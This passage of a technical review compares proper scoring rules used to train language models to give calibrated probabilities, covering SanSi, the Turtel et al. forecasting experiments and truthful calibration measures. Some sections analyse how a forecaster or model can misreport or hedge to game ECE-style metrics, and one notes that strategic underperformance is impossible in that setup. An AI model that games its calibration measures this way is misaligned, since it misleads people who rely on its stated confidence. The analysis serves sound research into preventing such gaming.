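A model can also learn its probabilities by sampling an option from them and receiving a reward for that choice. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward follows the linear rule, which favours certainty. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) subtracts from this reward the probability that the model gave the sampled option. A right answer given a probability of 0.9 then earns 0.1, and a wrong answer with the same probability earns −0.9.

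If the first of two options has a true probability of 0.7 and a model gives it 0.9, the model's average reward is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 when it samples the first option and 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2 when it samples the second, so training moves probability from the first to the second. When the model gives the first option 0.7, both averages and the expected update are zero.

The expected update follows the Brier score exactly. Let $q_a$ be the model's probability for option $a$, and let $y_a$ be 1 if that option is right and 0 otherwise. A policy-gradient step multiplies each reward by the gradient of the log probability of the sampled option. On average, this gives

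$$\sum_a q_a(y_a-q_a)\nabla\ln q_a=\sum_a (y_a-q_a)\nabla q_a=-\tfrac12\nabla\sum_a(q_a-y_a)^2 .$$

The result is the direction that reduces half the Brier score. Subtracting the group's average reward only scales the expected update, multiplying it by 31/32 for the groups of 32 samples that Gan and colleagues used.

This works only because the algorithm treats the subtracted probability as a constant. An algorithm that maximised the average reward itself would also account for how the subtracted amount changes with the probabilities. It would then assign 0.6 to an option with a 0.7 chance of being right, halfway between the true probability and an even split. The reward is therefore not a proper score, even though the update it produces is the gradient of one.

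Gan and colleagues do not divide by the group's standard deviation. With two options, the right one always receives a higher reward than the wrong one, so dividing would remove all information about how far the stated probability was from the outcome.

Their model, SanSi, gives a probability for each listed option without writing any text. They trained one version for 1,000 steps with a supervised loss, cross-entropy plus the Brier score. The other switched to the sampled reward after 200 steps. The table shows averages over three runs on about 10,000 test questions.

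| | Supervised loss | Sampled reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| ECE | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| Overly firm answers when the evidence was missing | 17.5% | 21.6% |

Accuracy was about the same, and the ECE was lower with the sampled reward in all three runs. But the sampled-reward model was worse at identifying questions it lacked the evidence to answer, for which an even spread of probability was correct.

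The comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling, because the supervised loss also included cross-entropy. A supervised model trained on cross-entropy alone had an ECE of 0.104, compared with 0.093 when the Brier score was added. Removing cross-entropy might therefore account for some of the improvement. Training a supervised model on the Brier score alone would show whether it does.

Sampling is unnecessary when the right answer is known. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) note in *Narrow Decision Models* that training directly on a proper score reaches the same optimum as a sampled reward, without the sampling noise. A sampled reward is more useful when a developer can check only the option the model chose.

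### Scoring a whole batch for calibration

ECE and similar measures are calculated over a set of forecasts, so a forecaster can sometimes improve the result by changing some reports to offset errors in others. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which each event's true probability is a random number between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster almost never gives the same report twice, so if the ECE groups only identical reports, each report is compared with a single outcome and the honest forecaster's ECE is about 0.48. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE of about 0.004 with 10,000 events. The honest forecaster has the lower average Brier loss, 0.241 compared with 0.250.

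Binning similar reports reduces the problem but does not remove it. With ten equal bins and 10,000 events, the honest forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.008, still twice that of a forecaster who always says 0.5.

Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every report with the average report never worsens the result on any calibration measure known before theirs, whatever the outcomes. This holds for ECE because it adds up the absolute errors of groups of reports, and merging groups lets opposite errors cancel. If one group has 6 more events than its reports implied and another has 4 fewer, the total error is 10, but merging the groups reduces it to 2. A model trained to minimise ECE could therefore do well by giving every question the same probability, which is a form of hedging across questions because it moves confident reports towards the average.

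Their alternative squares the errors instead. For each threshold, it adds up the differences between reports and outcomes separately for reports below and above the threshold, squares the two totals and adds them. The measure is the average of these sums over all thresholds, divided by the square of the number of questions. If the reports are honest and the events are independent, chance errors in the two groups are as likely to reinforce each other as to cancel, so merging the groups does not change the expected sum of squares. Honest reports therefore have the lowest expected error. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to more than two outcomes.

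Forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast can also improve their measured calibration by making false forecasts. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example from *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024), which began the systematic study of the problem. A forecaster first predicts 100 fair coin flips, then 100 events that certainly will not happen, then 100 that certainly will. If 56 flips come up heads, an honest forecaster has an ECE of 0.02. A dishonest forecaster can report 0.5 for 12 of the events that will not happen. Exactly 56 of the 112 events given a probability of 0.5 then happen, so the ECE is zero. The false reports raise the average Brier loss from 0.083 to 0.093.

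Gokul and colleagues prove that, in sequential forecasting, no calibration measure that reliably separates calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones can completely remove this kind of incentive to misreport. Bad luck can always make an honest forecaster's record look miscalibrated, and a few false reports would then make it look calibrated again. But their solution makes the incentive tiny by subtracting an allowance for chance error from an existing measure and adding a small multiple of the average Brier score, which penalises each false report.

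A measure made from proper scores can still give forecasters a reason to exaggerate their uncertainty. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows this for U-Calibration, which is the largest difference, over all proper scores, between the total loss of the forecasts and that of the best constant forecast. U-Calibration measures how much someone could lose by relying on the forecasts instead of the average frequency.

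Suppose rain has a 75 percent chance on half of the days and a 25 percent chance on the others. With honest forecasts, someone who takes precautions only when the chance is at least 74.9 percent will act on all the wetter days. If slightly fewer of those days than expected turn out rainy, that person would have done better by following the average frequency of about 50 percent and never acting. Forecasts of 60 and 40 percent avoid this problem because that person no longer acts. People with thresholds between 40 and 60 percent still benefit from the forecasts, by enough that bad luck rarely cancels that benefit. The hedged forecasts therefore have an expected error close to zero, while the honest forecaster's total error grows roughly with the square root of the number of days.

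The hedging incentive comes from choosing the worst proper score after seeing the outcomes. A sum of proper scores with weights fixed in advance does not create this incentive. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) uses such a sum to score language-model agents that report their chance of eventual success at every step of a task. The sum is strictly proper if every step has a positive weight, so only the true probability at each step gives the best expected score. By contrast, a version of ECE for these agents can give a perfect result both to the true probabilities and to forecasts that replace them with their bin averages.

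## Five proper rewards compared in one forecasting model

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to answer forecasting questions about news events, such as whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff in February 2026. They compared five proper scores as rewards, keeping the data, the number of training steps and the settings the same. The rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two less familiar ones, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8).

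In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, changing the score also changed which questions the model tried to answer. That cannot happen here, because the model forecasts events it cannot influence and gains nothing by failing on purpose. Turtel and colleagues trained the model with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. They also clipped each reported probability to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring it, which limits the log loss to 6.9.

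Each question came with summaries of news articles from before a cutoff date, and the outcome became known 7 to 90 days later. The event happened in 27.0 percent of the 7,076 training questions and 28.5 percent of the 965 test questions. For each training question, the model wrote eight responses, each with some reasoning and a probability. Training lasted 200 steps with a batch size of 32, so each model saw at most 6,400 questions, less than one pass through the data.

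### The beta family

Proper scores for yes-or-no events differ only in how much weight they give to each decision threshold. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, introduced a family of scores whose weights follow a beta distribution. The weight on threshold $t$ is

$$w(t)=\frac{t^{\alpha-1}(1-t)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

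where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. If the forecaster reports $r$, the loss is

$$\int_r^1(1-t)\,w(t)\,dt\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad \int_0^r t\,w(t)\,dt\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

Beta(1,1) gives every threshold the same weight and equals half the single-term Brier score. As $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both approach 0, the weights become proportional to those of the log score. The spherical score is not in the family. The table gives the weights for the two beta scores in the experiment, with Beta(1,1) for comparison.

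| Threshold | Beta(1,1) | Beta(2,8) | Beta(8,8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.44 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.28 | 3.14 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.000006 | 0.002 |

Beta(2,8) mostly penalises errors at low probabilities. Its loss is 0.8 for reporting 0 when the event happens, but 0.2 for reporting 1 when it does not happen. This would suit someone who worries more about missing a rare event than about a false alarm.

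Beta(8,8) is symmetric and gives almost no weight to errors at probabilities far from 0.5. If an event has a true probability of 0.05 and the model reports 0.15, the regret under Beta(8,8) is 0.00005, about a hundredth of the regret under Beta(1,1). The regret under Beta(2,8) is 0.017.

### Results on the test questions

Each model answered every test question five times, and the main results pool all the answers. In the table below, AUC measures how well the forecasts rank events. It is the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that did not. Higher is better for AUC, and lower is better for the other three measures.

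| Training reward | Log loss | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |
| None (original model) | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |

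Training with any of the five scores improved the forecasts. The model trained with the Brier score had the best Brier score and AUC, and the one trained with the log score had the best log loss and ECE. But most of the differences between scores were small compared with the benefit of training. Brier training lowered the Brier score by 0.0213 (95 percent confidence interval 0.0118 to 0.0314), while the gap between Brier and log training was 0.0005.

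Only the log and Brier models beat the others on the score they were trained on. If these differences came mainly from what each score rewards, all five models should have done so. The spherical and Beta(2,8) models each came third on their own score, behind the Brier and log models. The Beta(8,8) model had the worst Beta(8,8) loss of the five trained models, 0.1113 compared with 0.1078 for the Brier model, so training on that loss seems to have worked poorly even as a way to lower it.

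One likely reason is that most of the events did not happen, so a good forecaster gives many of them low probabilities. If a model's eight responses range from 0.05 to 0.15, they all get almost the same reward under Beta(8,8), so the model learns very little from comparing them. This would also explain why its ECE stayed close to the original model's.

The ranking of the models also depends on how many answers each forecast uses. With one answer per question, the Beta(2,8) model had the best Brier score (0.1653), log loss (0.5149) and ECE (0.0396). With the median of the five answers as the forecast, the Brier model had the best Brier score and log loss. The trained models are the same in each case, so these changes come only from how the researchers sampled and combined the answers.

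### Bias, information and noise

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score but make different kinds of errors. Ville Satopää, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier helped develop a method that separates bias, noise and information in forecasts. Bias means that forecasts are too high or too low on average. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes. Information is variation that follows the outcomes, such as higher forecasts for events that go on to happen. The method uses a statistical model that assumes normal distributions, so their estimated contributions do not add up exactly to the observed improvement.

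The next table shows how much each source of error contributed to the improvement over the original model, as a percentage of that model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means training made that source worse.

| Training reward | Bias | Noise | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.06 | 2.60 | 1.29 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 0.44 | 3.70 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | −0.38 | 2.16 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 0.36 | 1.90 |
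| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | −1.57 | 3.68 |

Reducing bias was the largest part of the improvement for every reward, although for Beta(8,8) the gain in information was almost as large. The log and Brier models both improved by just under 10 percent in total, but the log model did so with less noise and the Brier model with more information. These differences also appeared with single answers and with medians. The noise estimates for Beta(2,8) were less stable and changed sign between methods.

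Turtel and colleagues suggest that the better model may depend on how people use the forecasts. Averaging several forecasts removes some of the noise, so someone who can query a model many times may do better with a noisy but well-informed one, while someone who acts on a single forecast may prefer a less noisy one. The medians partly support this. Taking the median of five answers lowered the Brier model's score by 0.0038 and the log model's by 0.0026, the smallest gain of any model. But the Beta(8,8) model, which had the most estimated noise of the trained models, gained only 0.0030. Disagreement between answers to the same question is only part of what the method counts as noise.

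### Which differences survive repeated training

The results so far come from one training run per reward. Turtel and colleagues then trained three models with the log score and three with the Brier score, using a different random seed for each run.

| Measure | Log, three runs | Log, mean | Brier, three runs | Brier, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1651 | 0.1682, 0.1669, 0.1635 | 0.1662 |
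| ECE | 0.0336, 0.0312, 0.0632 | 0.0426 | 0.0732, 0.0589, 0.0645 | 0.0655 |
| Log loss | 0.5096, 0.5099, 0.5184 | 0.5126 | 0.5263, 0.5268, 0.5195 | 0.5242 |
| AUC | 0.7431, 0.7401, 0.7354 | 0.7395 | 0.7331, 0.7334, 0.7521 | 0.7395 |

The log models now have the better average Brier score, reversing the original order, and the Brier models no longer lead in AUC. The three Brier runs differ by up to 0.0047 in Brier score, about nine times the original gap between the log and Brier rewards. The original scores for the spherical model (0.1680) and the Beta(2,8) model (0.1677) fall within the range of these three runs, so a single run of each is not enough to show that either reward is worse than the Brier reward.

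The log models' advantage in calibration is more consistent, but not certain. Their average ECE is about a third lower, but the worst log run has a higher ECE than the best Brier run. All three log runs had lower log loss than all three Brier runs, as did the log model in the original pair. If the two rewards were equally good, all three log runs would beat all three Brier runs by chance one time in 20. That is weak evidence when there are four measures to choose from, though one would expect training on the log score to lower log loss.

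The Beta(8,8) model had a Brier score of 0.1731 and an ECE of 0.0954, both worse than in any of the six repeated runs. The difference is probably real, even though the researchers trained only one such model.

The difference in information and noise, which Turtel and colleagues regard as the clearest difference between the two rewards, also remained. The Brier models had more information than the log models, which lowered the estimated Brier score by 2.46 percent, but they also had more noise and bias, which raised it by 2.28 and 1.19 percent respectively.

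It may mean only that the Brier models spread their forecasts further apart, not that they learned more about the world. If a model keeps its ranking of the events but gives higher probabilities to likely events and lower ones to unlikely events, its estimated information and noise both rise while its AUC stays the same. The equal average AUCs in the repeated runs fit this explanation. So do the Brier models' higher log loss and ECE, if their forecasts were too extreme. The log score penalises overconfidence near 0 and 1 more heavily than the Brier score does, so training with it could plausibly produce more cautious forecasts.

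The repeated runs all used the same training questions and outcomes, so they don't measure how much the results depend on randomness in the outcomes. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested the effect of this randomness with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance and randomly replaced it with 100 or 0 accordingly, to imitate events that either happen or don't. In one run, a small Qwen model learned almost as well as it did from the exact answers. In another, which differed only in the random draws, it did little better than a model that had learned only the answer format. Levy's model was far smaller than GPT-OSS-120B and was trained with standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, so the effect may be weaker in the experiment by Turtel and colleagues. But the small gaps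 between their models could change again with different outcomes.

### Differences in length and settings

Average answer length ranged from 363 tokens for the spherical model to 2,692 for the Beta(8,8) model. None of the rewards depended on length, so these differences arose during training, either by chance or as an indirect effect of the score. The Brier and Beta(8,8) models wrote the longest answers and had the largest gains in information. Longer reasoning may have helped them use the news summaries better. If so, the score would have affected the forecasts partly by changing how much the models reasoned.

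All five rewards also used the same learning rate, which the researchers chose from a recommended range and did not tune for each score. This may have favoured some scores because their rewards vary by different amounts. If an event happens, raising its reported probability from 0.01 to 0.05 increases the log reward by 1.6, which is 20 times the increase from raising it from 0.48 to 0.52. Under the Brier score, the first increase is only about twice the second. A few surprising events can therefore affect a training step much more under the log score.

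The forecasting developer Mantic trained the same base model on about 10,000 similar questions. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, from March 2026, Mantic wrote that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, perhaps because the Brier score is bounded, but gave no figures for this comparison. The repeated runs by Turtel and colleagues show no clear sign of this instability, since the Brier scores of the three models trained with the log score were closer together than those of the three trained with the Brier score. Clipping the reported probabilities may have helped by bounding the log loss too.

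### Other experiments that change only the score

Reinforcement learning adds a lot of randomness, so a supervised comparison should give a cleaner test. Damani and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen classifier to read a question and another model's full solution, then predict whether the answer was right. They trained one with the log score (cross-entropy) and the other with the Brier score (squared error). Both judged the same answers, so the choice of scoring rule could not affect how often the answers were right.

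| Training questions | Test questions | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The classifiers were about equally well calibrated on the kind of question they had trained on. The gaps were larger on unfamiliar questions, where cross-entropy (the log score) did better after training on HotpotQA and squared error did better after training on mathematics. Neither loss generalised better in both cases.

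Damani and colleagues trained models with each of the two scores as a reward alongside correctness. The average ECE on unfamiliar questions was 0.21 for both, although the Brier model was better calibrated on HotpotQA itself.

*REHEARSE* (2025) compares the log score with another strictly proper score without changing a model's weights. The model plays a practice game in which it earns points for its stated confidence, and the record of the game then becomes part of its prompt. The comparison covered two models and two datasets, with five random seeds for each score. The log score did better on 11 of 16 combinations of model, dataset and measure, but the average gaps, 0.011 in ECE and 0.007 in Brier score, were smaller than the typical variation between seeds.

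All these comparisons involve two outcomes, so none tests locality or sensitivity to distance. The experiment by Ye and colleagues comes closer, because 190 of its 230 test events had more than two possible outcomes, and the average was about eight. In their two runs that did not divide by the standard deviation, the model trained with the Brier score had slightly lower Brier loss and log loss than the one trained with the log score.

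Part of this lead comes from formatting. The log model produced ten more unusable forecasts, which account for about 30 percent of the gap in Brier loss and 60 percent of the gap in log loss. The log reward also had a cap that made it slightly improper, and each reward was tested in only one run. The remaining gap is smaller than the variation one might expect between runs, so it is little evidence of whether a non-local score trains better forecasters.
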